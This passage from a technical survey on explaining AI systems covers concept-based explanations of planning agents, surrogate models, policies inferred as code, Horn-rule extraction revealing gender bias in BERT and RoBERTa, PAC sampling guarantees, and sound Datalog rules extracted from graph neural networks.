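Both differences are statistically significant. But the message that the switch must be on is just a rule of the game, so it is no surprise that it helped people play. Participants did not have to predict or explain what an agent would do.

### Missing concepts and unreliable classifiers

In the Montezuma tests, the vocabulary contained the right concept because the researchers had put it there. When a real user's vocabulary lacks the concept, the system detects the gap only if its search eliminates every candidate. Suppose nobody had mentioned the switch in Sokoban, but every successful push in the sample happened to be in the right half of the board. The system could then wrongly tell a user in the left half that pushing requires being in the right half.

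One missing concept can also make the rest of a vocabulary useless. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) measures the completeness of a set of concepts by how much of a model's accuracy above chance a second classifier can recover from those concepts alone. Its extreme example is a model that outputs whether an odd number of features are present. The full list of features scores 1, but removing any one feature lowers the score to 0.

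Sreedharan and colleagues suggest asking the user for more concepts, perhaps with a saliency map as a hint, and testing each one in the same way. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) reduces the labelling this requires by using concepts the system already has. In its simplified Minecraft world, a user wants the agent to keep out of a storage area, a concept the system lacks. The system can detect when the agent has a broken ladder, and the user tells it that the agent can get the ladder only inside the storage area. The states just before the agent picks up the ladder are therefore probably examples of the missing concept, and the user only has to confirm them.

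Some decisions may depend on patterns that no user has a word for. Sreedharan and Kambhampati mention the novel moves of the Go program AlphaGo, and conclude that an agent would have to teach people new concepts, a problem they believed nobody had begun to study. They still prefer this approach to forcing agents to make decisions in human concepts, because that would limit performance to what people's existing concepts allow. This limit is also a reason not to replace the original model with a good surrogate. Another is that the planning model covers only a few actions near two plans, so it could not run the agent.

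A different problem is that classifier errors can eliminate the correct candidate. A classifier that is right 99.7 percent of the time still makes more than one mistake in 500 samples on average, and one mistake can be enough, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge. The version that Sreedharan and colleagues used in their experiments therefore lowers a candidate's probability when the concept seems absent, and drops the candidate only when its probability falls below 0.01. This calculation assumes that the classifiers' own reliability estimates are accurate and that concepts are independent, although the researchers noticed that many of the students' concepts overlapped or even meant the same thing.

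### Facts about the task or reasons of the agent

A correct precondition is a fact about the game, so it would be the same for any agent, including one that jumps over everything, dangerous or not. In the Sokoban tests, the explanations did not concern an AI agent's choice, because the researchers had produced both the preferred plan and the alternative.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati accept this limit. They distinguish a *preference account*, which explains why one plan is better than another, from a *process account*, which explains how the system arrived at its choice, and consider their approach best suited to the former. Their approach also accounts for the agent's choice if the agent reasons correctly with its internal model, but they concede that this is often hard to guarantee for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They propose testing an explanation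 by changing the concept it uses, for instance by removing the skull, and checking whether the agent acts differently. They also propose training the concept classifiers on the agent's internal activations, which would tie the concepts more closely to what the agent computes.

A preference account is enough for someone who is planning with the agent and wants to know whether their own idea would work. A safety inspector needs a process account to know what the agent will do near the next skull. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues, including Sreedharan, likewise separates explanations of an agent's decisions, its algorithm and its environment.

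For agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals, the two kinds of account can be the same. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) draws its answers from the agent's own tree of goals and actions, so, as with MYCIN, no surrogate is needed. It uses the "and not F" in a question to select only the reasons that bear on the difference between the two actions.

### A surrogate for a survey boat

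A surrogate fitted to an agent's behaviour comes closer to a process account. In *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) built one for uncrewed survey boats. A decision tree uses five features of the boat's state to predict which of six behaviours the boat is engaged in, such as surveying or avoiding an obstacle. One way to identify the cause of the behaviour is to use *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The system records the vessel, behaviour, cause and time in a knowledge base, and a rule-based generator turns each record into a sentence.

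In data from ten simulated missions, the tree's predictions matched the boat's behaviour about 90 percent of the time. They matched on 99 percent of 1,331 records from a trial on the Charles River in Boston, but that trial did not include holding position, which the tree sometimes confused with other behaviours in simulation. The developers suspect that the remaining errors arise because the five features omit part of the boat's internal state, a gap like a missing concept. In one scenario, the system gave a false explanation because the feature for progress did not show that a survey had already begun. Gavriilidis and colleagues evaluated the explanations only informally.

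### Policies inferred as code

An agent's *policy* determines what it does in each situation. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) cites work dating back to 2018 that approximates policies with programs. Each such program is a surrogate for the whole agent, unlike the programs that approximate single attention heads.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, infer the program from as few as 20 observed steps. In their method, ROTE, a language model writes 30 candidate Python programs. ROTE weights each program by how well it predicts the agent's observed actions, then combines the weighted predictions to predict the next action. The researchers tested ROTE in a small grid world, on agents that followed ten handwritten scripts (such as patrolling the walls clockwise) and on people who acted out the same tasks. They also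 tested it on language models controlling a robot in a simulated household. The table shows each method's best result, measured as the share of actions predicted correctly. AutoToM infers an agent's beliefs and goals instead of a program.

| Observed agent | What was predicted | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents | Next ten actions | 52% | 34% | 20% |
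| People | Next ten actions | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robot | Next action | 54% | 33% | 5% |

The grid world has six actions, so random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time. ROTE predicted people's next action about as well as human observers did, but a program that gets two of every three later actions wrong explains little of what a person is doing. Using only the most likely program did not appreciably change accuracy, so a reader would not have to study all 30. Jha and colleagues did not test whether people learn anything from reading the code, which probably depends partly on its length. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which trains readable programs to make decisions themselves, limits their depth to four because people find large programs hard to understand.

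Agreement can be much higher when the agents are simple and the surrogate's builder can query them at will. Wang, Bulitko and colleagues (2026), in *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation*, studied simulated creatures that search for grass, each controlled by an evolved neural network with 300 weights. They trained a small transformer on 450,100 random formulas to write a formula that fits a sample of inputs and actions. On 243 evolved creatures, it averaged 0.63 or 4.08 seconds per creature, depending on how many alternatives it considered. Its formulas were on average more accurate than those from a 45-minute evolutionary search.

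For one creature in a preliminary experiment, the transformer produced

argmax(grass to the left, grass above, grass to the right, age).

The creature moves left, up or right, in whichever direction has the most grass, but moves down once its age, on a scale from 0 to 1, is greater than all three grass amounts. The formula matched the network on 509 of 512 test inputs. Those inputs were random, so agreement could be lower in the situations the creature actually meets. The formula also has the limitation Clancey found in MYCIN's rules. It shows that old age sends the creature downward, but not why.

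## Horn rules learned by questioning a language model

For most of the surrogates described so far, researchers measured agreement only after building the surrogate, on whatever inputs they had. Computational learning theory instead studies which questions a learning program should ask an unknown system so that the theory it learns is correct, or probably close to correct. In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) used one of the field's classic algorithms to extract if-then rules about which pronoun a language model predicts for a nurse or a footballer.

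### Questions about cases and about theories

Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) describes *exact learning*, in which a learner identifies a hidden concept, the target, by asking questions. In a *membership question*, the learner asks whether one case belongs to the target. In an *equivalence question*, the learner proposes a whole theory and is told either that it is right or that it is wrong, with a case on which it fails. In Angluin's example, the learner must work out when one poker hand beats another. It can ask whether a particular hand with a pair of twos beats one with a pair of jacks (it does not). It can also propose that a hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value, and receive the same two hands as a counterexample.

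The theories here consist of *Horn rules*. A Horn rule has any number of conditions joined by "and", and a single conclusion. The conclusion can be "false", which means that the conditions never occur together, but it cannot contain "or". This restriction lets a reasoner work out in polynomial time what follows from a set of Horn rules, or whether two sets are equivalent.

Angluin, Frazier and Pitt (1992), in *Learning Conjunctions of Horn Clauses*, gave an efficient algorithm for learning such rules. Suppose a model accepts or rejects parcels and follows two rules that the learner does not know. A parcel going abroad with a laptop needs a battery declaration, and a parcel going abroad with a battery declaration needs a warning label. One possible run, adapted from theirs, goes as follows:

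1. The learner starts with no rules, so its theory accepts everything. The first counterexample is a rejected parcel that is going abroad with a laptop and a declaration but no label. It must break a rule whose conditions are among the features it has and whose conclusion is missing. The learner adds both candidates, "abroad, laptop and declaration → label" and "abroad, laptop and declaration → false". An accepted parcel with all four features then refutes the second.
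2. The surviving rule is correct but too narrow. The next counterexample is a rejected parcel going abroad with a laptop and a label but no declaration. The two rejected parcels share "abroad" and "laptop", so the learner asks whether the model would accept a parcel with only those features. It would not, and this smaller case replaces the first. After accepted parcels have refuted the wrong candidates, "abroad and laptop → declaration" and "abroad and laptop → label" remain.
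3. The model also rejects a parcel going abroad with only a declaration. This parcel shares just "abroad" with the stored case, and the model accepts a parcel with that feature alone. The learner therefore stores the new case separately and obtains "abroad and declaration → label". The next equivalence question gets a yes.

One of the three final rules is redundant, but together the three are equivalent to the model's two rules. For a target with m rules over n features, an improved version of the algorithm needs at most about m × n equivalence questions and m² × n membership questions.

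The algorithm needs both membership and equivalence questions. *On the Complexity of Learning Description Logic Ontologies* (Ozaki, 2021) describes a family of 2ⁿ rule sets built so that each membership question eliminates at most one of them. With 30 pairs of features, finding the right set could take more than a billion membership questions. Angluin and colleagues report that equivalence questions alone are not enough for efficient learning either.

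### When the model does not follow Horn rules

Blum and colleagues name three obstacles to using this algorithm on a neural network. One is that a network can answer a membership question by classifying a case, but it cannot answer an equivalence question, which is whether a theory matches the network. They replace each equivalence question with a batch of random cases. If the theory and the network disagree on a case, that case serves as the counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, the learner accepts the theory.

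Another obstacle is that the algorithm works with lists of yes-or-no features while a language model works with text, so a lookup table and a template sentence are used to convert between them.

The remaining obstacle is that the original algorithm may never stop if a network's behaviour can't be expressed as a set of Horn rules, and it rarely can. For example, the lending model from the first section approves applicants who have a steady income and either a home or a guarantor. Suppose the learner finds that the model refuses someone with only a steady income. The candidate rules are that every approved applicant with a steady income has a home, that every such applicant has a guarantor, and that no approved applicant has a steady income. An approved applicant with a home and no guarantor refutes the last two, and one with a guarantor and no home refutes the first. The learner then has no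 rule that excludes the refused applicant, so it can receive the same one again.

Blum and colleagues therefore aim for the *Horn envelope*, the tightest Horn theory that admits every case the target model admits. The envelope may also admit cases the model rejects. For the lending model, the envelope is the single rule that every approved applicant has a steady income. This is the surrogate "x1" from the first section, which is complete for approval but not sound.

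Their version of the algorithm stores the accepted cases. The two approved applicants above have only a steady income in common, and a steady income is all the refused applicant has. When the features shared by two accepted cases make up a rejected case, any Horn rule that excludes the rejected case also excludes at least one of the accepted ones. The algorithm then sets the rejected case aside and blocks it with a non-Horn rule, here "income → home or guarantor". It returns only the Horn rules, so in this example its output omits half of the lending policy.

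The algorithm always stops if its questions are answered correctly, but the number of questions grows with the number of rejected cases that no Horn rule can exclude, and there may be exponentially many such cases. Blum and colleagues prove that a method that was always fast could also be used to learn arbitrary logical formulas quickly, which researchers believe is hard. The proof gives each feature a partner that stands for its opposite. With the partner features "no home" and "no guarantor", the rule "income → home or guarantor" becomes "income, no home and no guarantor → false", which is a Horn rule. How much of a model the Horn envelope captures therefore depends partly on the choice of features.

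### Rules about occupations and pronouns

The experiments used the base and large versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa, four small models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in blanks in sentences. Each case consisted of a period of birth, a continent, an occupation and a gender. A program turned the first three into a sentence such as "____ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer". The answer to the membership question was yes if the model filled the blank with the pronoun matching the case's gender.

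Any attribute except gender could also be "unknown" in the sentence. The algorithm needs this option because it keeps only what two cases share, and two nurses from different continents share no continent.

The researchers ran the algorithm ten times on each model with limits of 50, 100 and 200 equivalence questions. The table shows the rules about occupations that appeared in all ten runs with the 200-question limit.

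| Rule | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never "he" for a nurse | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never "she" for a priest, footballer, banker or mathematician | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Never "she" for a lawyer | yes | except in Australia | yes | yes |
| Never "she" for a diplomat | yes | yes | yes | except in Oceania |
| Never "he" for a dancer | – | yes | – | yes |
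| Never "he" for a singer | – | yes | – | – |
| Never "he" for a fashion designer | – | – | – | yes |

The stereotypes were expected, because Blum and colleagues had chosen ten occupations for which simpler tests had already shown a clear bias. In one of those tests, about a male nurse born in Germany in 1905, a model gave "she" a probability of 79 percent and "he" 7 percent. The exceptions are more informative, because an average bias score for lawyers would not show BERT-large's exception for Australia.

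A model with a dash may still be biased, because a Horn rule allows no exceptions. A model that chose "she" for nearly every dancer would produce no general rule. For BERT-base, most runs produced separate rules against "he" for dancers from Europe, North America and South America.

A run with 200 equivalence questions took about 12 hours for BERT-base and almost 16 for RoBERTa-large, but the template can produce only 660 different sentences (six periods, ten places and eleven occupations, counting "unknown" as one of each). Testing the model once on each sentence would have recorded all its answers. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on a language model, but not that it is needed for a vocabulary this small.

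### What the samples guarantee

Random batches cannot show that a theory is exactly right, but they can support a weaker claim, that it is *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The claim has two parameters. The error ε is the largest share of inputs on which the theory may disagree with the target, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that the procedure produces a theory worse than that. Angluin showed that a learner achieves this if it replaces its i-th equivalence question with

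q_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

random cases, rounded up, a formula that *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) still uses. With ε = δ = 0.1, the first question needs 30 cases and the tenth 93.

A theory that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs agrees with the target on one random case with probability below 1 − ε, and on q_i cases with probability below (1 − ε)^q_i. The formula for q_i keeps this probability to at most δ/2ⁱ. The chance of ever accepting such a theory is therefore at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 and so on, which never exceeds δ, however many theories the learner tries. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra cases. Lowering δ to 0.01 raises the first batch from 30 to 53, while lowering ε to 0.01 raises it to 300.

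The rules in the table do not have this guarantee. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* that the limit on equivalence questions could stop the algorithm before a theory had passed its test. At ε = δ = 0.1, the hundredth question alone would require up to 717 cases, more than the number of sentences the template can produce.

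If the model does not follow Horn rules, even a finished run has a limited guarantee, because the test applies to the Horn rules together with the extra rules that block the cases set aside. The Horn rules alone may agree with the model much less often, as "x1" did in the first section when many applicants had only a steady income. The model still rarely accepts a case that the Horn rules exclude.

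The guarantee also holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Blum and colleagues generated random combinations of attributes, which may not resemble the sentences people write. They cite earlier work in which changing the tense of a template changed the associations between gender and occupation, so a rule learned from "is a nurse" might fail for "was a nurse".

The learned rules can miss rare inputs entirely. In one of Angluin's examples, the target accepts a single string of n zeros and ones and rejects the other 2ⁿ − 1. A learner that never draws the right string can name a wrong one and still count as approximately correct. A guarantee of approximate correctness would therefore not help an auditor looking for a secret phrase that changes a model's behaviour, however small δ was. Ruling out the phrase would take a guarantee for every input, which researchers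 have obtained for rules extracted from some graph neural networks.

Finally, like a fidelity score, the guarantee concerns the model's answers to prompts and not its internal reasons.

### Decision trees and automata

Ozaki and colleagues extracted decision trees with a PAC guarantee from the same four models. Their algorithm, TREPAC, draws one random sample, has the model label it and grows a tree from the labeled data. Trepan generates more inputs for each branch, but in TREPAC such inputs would no longer follow the distribution that the guarantee refers to.

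Small trees rarely fit a sample perfectly, so the researchers derived a sample size that allows up to k errors:

m ≥ (1/ε)[ln(|H|(k + 1)ε^(1−k)/δ) + k] + k,

where |H| is the number of possible trees. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.1, ten errors and trees of ten tests, this gives 409 cases. Their proof relaxes one inequality in the wrong direction, so it does not establish the formula in general. At these settings the sample is nevertheless large enough. By a direct calculation with the binomial distribution, the chance that any tree with an error above 20 percent makes ten or fewer mistakes on the sample is well below 1 percent.

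The template allowed only 360 sentences because it had eight occupations and no "unknown" values. The researchers could therefore also compare the trees with the models on every sentence. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Model | Disagreement on the sample | Disagreement on all 360 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| BERT-large | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.0% | 5.6% |
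| RoBERTa-large | 1.3% | 2.7% |

All the averages are far below the permitted 20 percent but about two to four times as high as on the sample. The guarantee also does not hold for any tree with more than ten errors on its sample. RoBERTa-base averaged 8.2 errors with a standard deviation of 4.4, so some of its trees probably had more than ten. Occupation mattered most in the trees, followed by period and place, and the most common rule was again that a nurse is "she".

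Others have applied Angluin's questions to *automata*, machines that read a sequence one symbol at a time and move between a limited number of states. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) answers equivalence questions by comparing the proposed automaton with a simplified map of the network's internal states. Every state of the final automaton is supported by a concrete input to the network.

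*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) extends extraction to automata that can also store data values. It returns to random sampling because an automaton generally can't be compared exactly with an opaque network. Its test allows some disagreement. For example, if an automaton disagrees with the network on at most 30 of 600 random sequences, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence that they agree on at least 90 percent of sequences from that distribution.

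In *L\*LM* (2024), a language model answers an automaton learner's membership questions with "yes", "no" or "unsure". "Unsure" matters when the aim is to learn a task from the model, because the model may be unable to classify some cases. Blum and colleagues did not need it because they were studying the model itself, so whichever pronoun it predicts is by definition the correct answer.

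## Datalog rules extracted from graph neural networks

Under the sampling guarantees in the previous section, the rules can still fail on rare inputs. For certain *graph neural networks*, which predict missing facts in large collections of data, a research group at the University of Oxford can prove that a rule holds on every possible input. The group also studied a widely used type of these networks after ordinary training and found that no rule in the language Datalog was correct on every input, even for networks that were more than 99 percent accurate.

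### How a graph neural network predicts facts

In a knowledge graph, like the one that described the cough patients, some facts give a thing a property, such as Professor(Ana), and others connect two things, such as advises(Ana, Ben). The things are the graph's nodes, and the connections are labelled arrows between them. Most knowledge graphs lack many true facts, and *link prediction* is the task of working out which missing connections are true.

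A graph neural network starts by giving each node a list of numbers, with a 1 for every property the thing has and a 0 for every property it lacks. Each layer then computes a new list v′ for a node from its current list v and the lists u of its neighbours:

v′ = σ(b + Av + Σ_c B_c Σ u).

The network learns the matrices A and B_c and the constants b during training. Each type of connection c has its own matrix B_c, and the inner sum covers the neighbours that the node reaches through c. Some networks take the maximum or the average of the neighbours' lists instead of the sum. The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. After the last layer, the network predicts a property for every node whose number for that property reaches a threshold.

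These layers change the numbers at the nodes but cannot add an arrow. For link prediction, the Oxford group therefore often adds a node for each pair of things that a fact already connects, so that "advises" becomes a property of the pair (Ana, Ben). The network can then predict further connections between Ana and Ben, but it cannot predict a connection between two people whom no fact connects.

### Soundness on every dataset

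*Datalog* is a simple language of if-then rules over facts. One possible rule is advises(x, y) → Professor(x), which means that anyone who advises somebody is a professor. Let P(D) be the facts that a set of rules P derives from a dataset D when an engine applies each rule once, and let N(D) be the facts that the network predicts from D. The definitions from the first section then become:

- P is sound for the network if P(D) ⊆ N(D) for every dataset D.
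- P is complete for the network if N(D) ⊆ P(D) for every dataset D.

If both hold, the rules and the network are equivalent. A knowledge graph can have any number of nodes, so "every dataset" covers infinitely many inputs.

Basic Datalog is *monotonic*, which means that adding facts never removes a conclusion, because a rule applies whenever the facts in its conditions are present. Formally, if D ⊆ D′, then P(D) ⊆ P(D′), where P(D) is the set of facts that program P derives from dataset D. Most graph neural networks are not monotonic, because a negative weight allows a new fact to lower a score. For example, a network might predict that Ana is a professor because she advises Ben, but no longer predict this once the dataset also includes the fact that she is enrolled in a course. No set of basic Datalog rules can match such a network exactly, although individual rules could still be sound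 for it.

### Networks that Datalog matches exactly

Earlier systems, such as Neural-LP (2017) and DRUM (2019), also extracted Datalog rules from neural networks. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) reports that later analyses showed these rules could derive facts that the network did not predict and miss facts that it did. The rules were therefore neither sound nor complete. The later work also showed how to adapt both systems so that their rules are sound and complete.

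*Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, by Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues at Oxford, introduced graph neural networks whose every prediction is also a logical inference in Datalog. To achieve this, the group changed the network so that it has no negative weights and takes the maximum over a node's neighbours.

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, proved that Datalog rules can also match networks that add up their neighbours' numbers, provided the weights are non-negative. These networks looked harder to match because a sum can depend on any number of neighbours, whereas a rule mentions a fixed number. Suppose a one-layer network predicts that a paper is influential when its score reaches 1, and each prize-winning paper that cites it adds 0.3. Four such citations are enough, and more don't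 change the prediction. A Datalog rule can express this by requiring that four different prize-winning papers cite the paper.

In general, the number of neighbours that a layer needs to consider is at most

⌈(β − b) / (w · ε)⌉,

where β is the total the layer has to reach, b is its smallest constant, w is its smallest positive weight and ε is the smallest positive number a neighbour can have. In the example this is 1/0.3, rounded up to 4. The equivalent set of rules then consists of every sound rule up to a certain size whose conditions form a tree, branching from x to its neighbours and then to their neighbours. For networks that use only the maximum, the reverse also holds. Any set of such tree-shaped rules without "all different" conditions has an equivalent network.

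The number of candidate rules is very large. Even with one property, one type of connection and trees only two steps deep, Tena Cucala and colleagues' upper bound for these simpler rules can reach 2²⁴, or about 17 million. They showed that extraction is possible in principle but left a practical procedure for later work. The rules found in the experiments below are sound for the network but may not be complete, because the searches were mostly limited to short rules.

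### Safe channels and the substitution check

Morris and colleagues then studied a version of R-GCN that sums over neighbours. R-GCN is a popular network for knowledge graphs that allows negative weights. A *channel* is one position in a node's list of numbers, and each channel in the last layer corresponds to one property that the network can predict. Some channels may be monotonic even if the whole network is not, and it may be possible to extract sound rules for those channels.

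A channel is *safe* if it has no negative weights and gives zero weight to every unsafe channel in the previous layer. All channels are safe at the start. In the following example, the previous layer has four channels, the third of which is unsafe, and neighbours have no influence. Each row contains the weights for one new channel.

| New channel | Input 1 (safe) | Input 2 (safe) | Input 3 (unsafe) | Input 4 (safe) | Result |
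|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | unsafe |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | safe |
| 3 | −8 | −1 | 0 | −2 | unsafe |

Channel 1 is unsafe because it uses input 3, and channel 3 because it has negative weights. The number in a safe channel never falls when facts are added to the data. Some unsafe channels also never fall. For example, if a number never rises, a channel that multiplies it by −2 never falls. Morris and colleagues therefore also classify channels more finely, by the direction in which each can move.

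If adding facts to a dataset cannot lower a channel's value, a few runs of the network are enough to decide whether a rule for that channel is sound on all datasets. To check advises(x, y) → Professor(x), one replaces the variables with constants, which gives only two cases up to renaming, advises(a, b) and advises(a, a). The rule is sound exactly when the network predicts Professor(a) from each of these one-fact datasets. Two cases are enough because any larger dataset to which the rule applies contains a renamed copy of one of them, the network's predictions do not depend on names, and the additional facts cannot lower the score. This shortcut does not work for arbitrary networks, and checking a rule for them can take a great deal of computation.

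### Channels for which no rule is sound

Morris and colleagues also identified *unbounded* channels, for which they can prove that no Datalog rule is sound. Suppose a two-layer network gives Ana a score of 3 for "professor" because she advises Ben, and the threshold is 1. In the proof, they add a new node next to Ana and attach many more nodes to it. They choose the properties and connections of these extra nodes so that each one increases a number at the first new node, and that number has a negative weight in Ana's score. If each extra node lowers the score by 0.1, 21 of them bring it down to 0.9, and the network stops predicting that she is a professor.

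The fact advises(Ana, Ben) is still in the data, so the rule still concludes that Ana is a professor. The rule is therefore unsound. Any other rule with this conclusion is unsound for the same reason, since adding enough nodes can outweigh the contribution of its conditions. A program checks whether a channel is unbounded by trying combinations of starting properties and connection types and testing whether their effect on the channel is negative. Trying every combination is usually impractical, so the researchers sampled 1,000 for each network.

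The researchers trained networks on three standard benchmarks and on datasets with planted rules. They made the planted datasets by taking WordNet, a graph of word meanings, or Freebase, a graph of general facts, and adding every fact that follows from a known set of simple rules. In every experiment, all the channels of the ordinary R-GCN networks were unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of them. On one version of WordNet, in which most of the facts to predict follow from rules of the form R(x, y) → S(x, y), the ordinary network was 99.66 percent accurate. A second network, whose negative weights the researchers set to zero after every training step, had almost the same accuracy, 99.67 percent, but 98 percent of the planted rules were sound for it.

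Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is weak evidence that a network has learned the rules behind its data. However, their standard is very strict, because a single counterexample makes a rule unsound, even one involving a node with thousands of neighbours that no real graph contains. A network could therefore fail it and still follow the planted rules on almost all realistic data.

The pair nodes used for link prediction widen this gap. The node for (Ana, Ben) is connected only to Ana, Ben and the reversed pair (Ben, Ana). Some graphs that the proof allows therefore do not represent any knowledge graph, and a rule that fails only on those graphs would still hold for the complete system. Morris and colleagues mention looser definitions of soundness as future work.

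### The price of sound rules

The researchers tried a compromise between ordinary training and removing all negative weights. After each pass through the training data, they set the smallest weights to zero until more than a chosen share of the output channels could no longer fall. The table shows averages over ten runs. The planted dataset is a version of WordNet that includes rules with exceptions, of the form "R(x, y) implies T(x, y) unless y has a connection of type S". NELLv1 is a standard benchmark, and its last column in the table counts sound rules with one or two conditions.

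| Training | Planted: accuracy | Planted rules without exceptions that are sound | NELLv1: accuracy | NELLv1: sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0% | 60.4% | 0 |
| More than 0% of channels cannot fall | 79.5% | 0% | 61.2% | 10 |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% | 67.4% | 805 |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% | 71.5% | 1,064 |
| No negative weights | 66.9% | 52% | 91.9% | 3,326 |

Requiring sound rules lowered accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on the planted dataset. The restricted network has no negative weights, so it cannot represent exceptions, and the researchers chose false examples to penalise ignoring them. On a similar dataset, the restricted network found 85 percent of the true facts, but only 59 percent of its predictions were correct, which suggests that it had learned the rules without their exceptions.

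On NELLv1, accuracy rose with the number of sound rules, so there was no trade-off. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from how the researchers set the prediction threshold. They chose it on a separate validation set in which most pairs did not occur together in any input fact, so they had few examples to guide them. On that set, the ordinary network ranked the facts slightly better than the restricted one.

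### Absurd rules that the networks had learned

A sound rule describes the network correctly but can still be false about the world. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) provides an extreme case. It replaces the pair nodes with a *scoring function*, which combines the number lists of any two things into a score for each possible connection. This lets the network also connect things that no fact has connected before. With non-negative weights, many scoring functions remain monotonic, and the substitution check still works.

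With a scoring function called NAM, an average of 970 out of 980 possible one-condition rules were sound on NELLv1, because the network classified almost every candidate fact as true. It found all the true facts, but only 52 percent of its predictions were correct. A large number of sound rules therefore doesn't show that a network is good or that the rules explain it usefully.

The design of these networks can also make them follow absurd rules. For example, a network may follow the rule that x is a grandparent of y if x is a parent of z and z is a parent of y. If the network uses the maximum over neighbours and has a monotonic scoring function, this rule can be sound only if a more general one is too, such as the rule that anyone who has a child is a grandparent of anyone who has a parent. The network computes the numbers for x and y separately, so it cannot require that the same z connects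 them. The scoring function DistMult gives the same score in both directions, so a network that uses it to predict that Ana is Ben's parent also predicts that Ben is Ana's parent.

Morris and Horrocks (2025) show in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* that averaging over neighbours is not monotonic, even without negative weights, because a new neighbour without a property lowers the average for that property. One mean-aggregation network predicts a property exactly when at least half of a node's neighbours have it, which no formula of first-order logic can express.

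Few monotonic rules can be sound for these networks. Suppose it is a sound rule that anyone who advises a graduate student is a professor. The rule then also applies to someone who advises one graduate student and a million people about whom nothing is known. That one student barely affects the average, so the network must in effect predict "professor" for anyone who advises anybody. Morris and Horrocks prove that every sound rule in a broad class of monotonic rules follows from simpler sound rules like this one, which mention only a thing's own properties and whether it has any neighbour of a given type. Each simpler rule can be checked by running the network once on a tiny dataset.

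The researchers trained networks with and without negative weights on seven datasets, then searched the networks without negative weights for sound rules. LUBM is a benchmark about universities, where the task is to predict properties such as being a professor. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules with conditions | Sound rules without conditions |
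|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 | 2 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 | 29 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 | 0 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 | 0 |
| WordNet, planted R(x, y) → S(x, y) | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 | 0 |
| WordNet, planted R(x, y) → R(y, x) | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| WordNet, planted exceptions | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 | 0 |

The counts leave out rules that follow from shorter ones. For the first three datasets, the search covered only short rules (those with a single condition for FB237v1).

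Some extracted rules have no conditions, so they apply to everything. On LUBM, one such rule was that everything is a publication. Publications in this dataset have no incoming connections, so a network has to recognise them from almost no information. With non-negative weights, an entity about which nothing is known gets the lowest possible score. If that score is high enough for "publication", the network also classifies every professor and department as a publication. The networks had learned this rule, although their average accuracy on LUBM was 91.5 percent. On FB237v1, a network had on average 29 relations that it predicted for every pair of entities it considered.

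The last column shows how exact rules can help test a network. A developer who reads a rule saying that everything is a publication can tell that something is wrong without having to find a misclassified professor. However, on the dataset with planted symmetry rules, the restricted networks classified every test case correctly but had almost no sound rules, because a sound rule for an averaging network cannot swap x and y. Morris and colleagues used the same dataset to train networks that sum over neighbours and have no negative weights, and all the planted rules were sound for those networks.

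Morris and Horrocks can still give a sound rule for any single prediction by describing the node's surroundings, including exactly how many neighbours of each type it has. On LUBM, these rules had 25 conditions on average. One of the shorter rules also worked for all but about 22 of 1,990 correct predictions, although when the prediction was that a node is a publication, that rule could simply be that everything is a publication.

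### Networks that are logical formulas

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are logical operations from the start. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) does this for ordinary feed-forward networks, which have no graph structure. Łukasiewicz logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. "Not x" is 1 − x, "x or y" is min(1, x + y), and "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), so "x and y" is completely false when x and y are both half true.

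A neuron that adds its weighted inputs and a constant, then limits the result to between 0 and 1, can compute exactly these operations. With two inputs of weight 1, it computes "and" if the constant is −1 and "or" if the constant is 0. A weight of −1 negates an input if the constant is adjusted to match. If all weights are −1, 0 or 1 and every constant has a suitable value, the whole network can be read as a formula without approximation.

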